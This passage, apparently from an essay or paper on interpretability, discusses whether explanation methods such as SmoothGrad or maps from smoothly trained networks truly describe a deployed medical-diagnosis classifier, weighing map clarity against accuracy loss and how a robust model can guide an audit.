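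The objection is weak if the hospital has not yet chosen a network. If it deploys the smoothly trained one, the plain gradient describes the model that makes the diagnoses rather than a blurred substitute. The hospital can then weigh clearer maps against any loss of accuracy. A loss of half a point, as in Ismail and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, might be acceptable. With a loss of 19 points, the maps would be clearer, but many more of the diagnoses they explain would be wrong.

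The hospital could also deploy the blurred function by averaging the network's outputs over noisy copies of each image, as in randomised smoothing. SmoothGrad would then explain the deployed model, apart from sampling error. But each diagnosis would need many passes through the network, and the network would probably need training on noisy images to stay accurate.

Changing the model is also acceptable when the question is about the data. McClure and colleagues wanted to know which brain regions distinguish one task from another, so any accurate network would do. Even in an audit of the original network, a second model can suggest what to look for. If a robust network's map highlights a mark beside the lesion, the investigators can erase the mark from the photograph and see whether the original network changes its diagnosis. The absence of such a mark from the robust map doesn't show whether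 the original network uses one.
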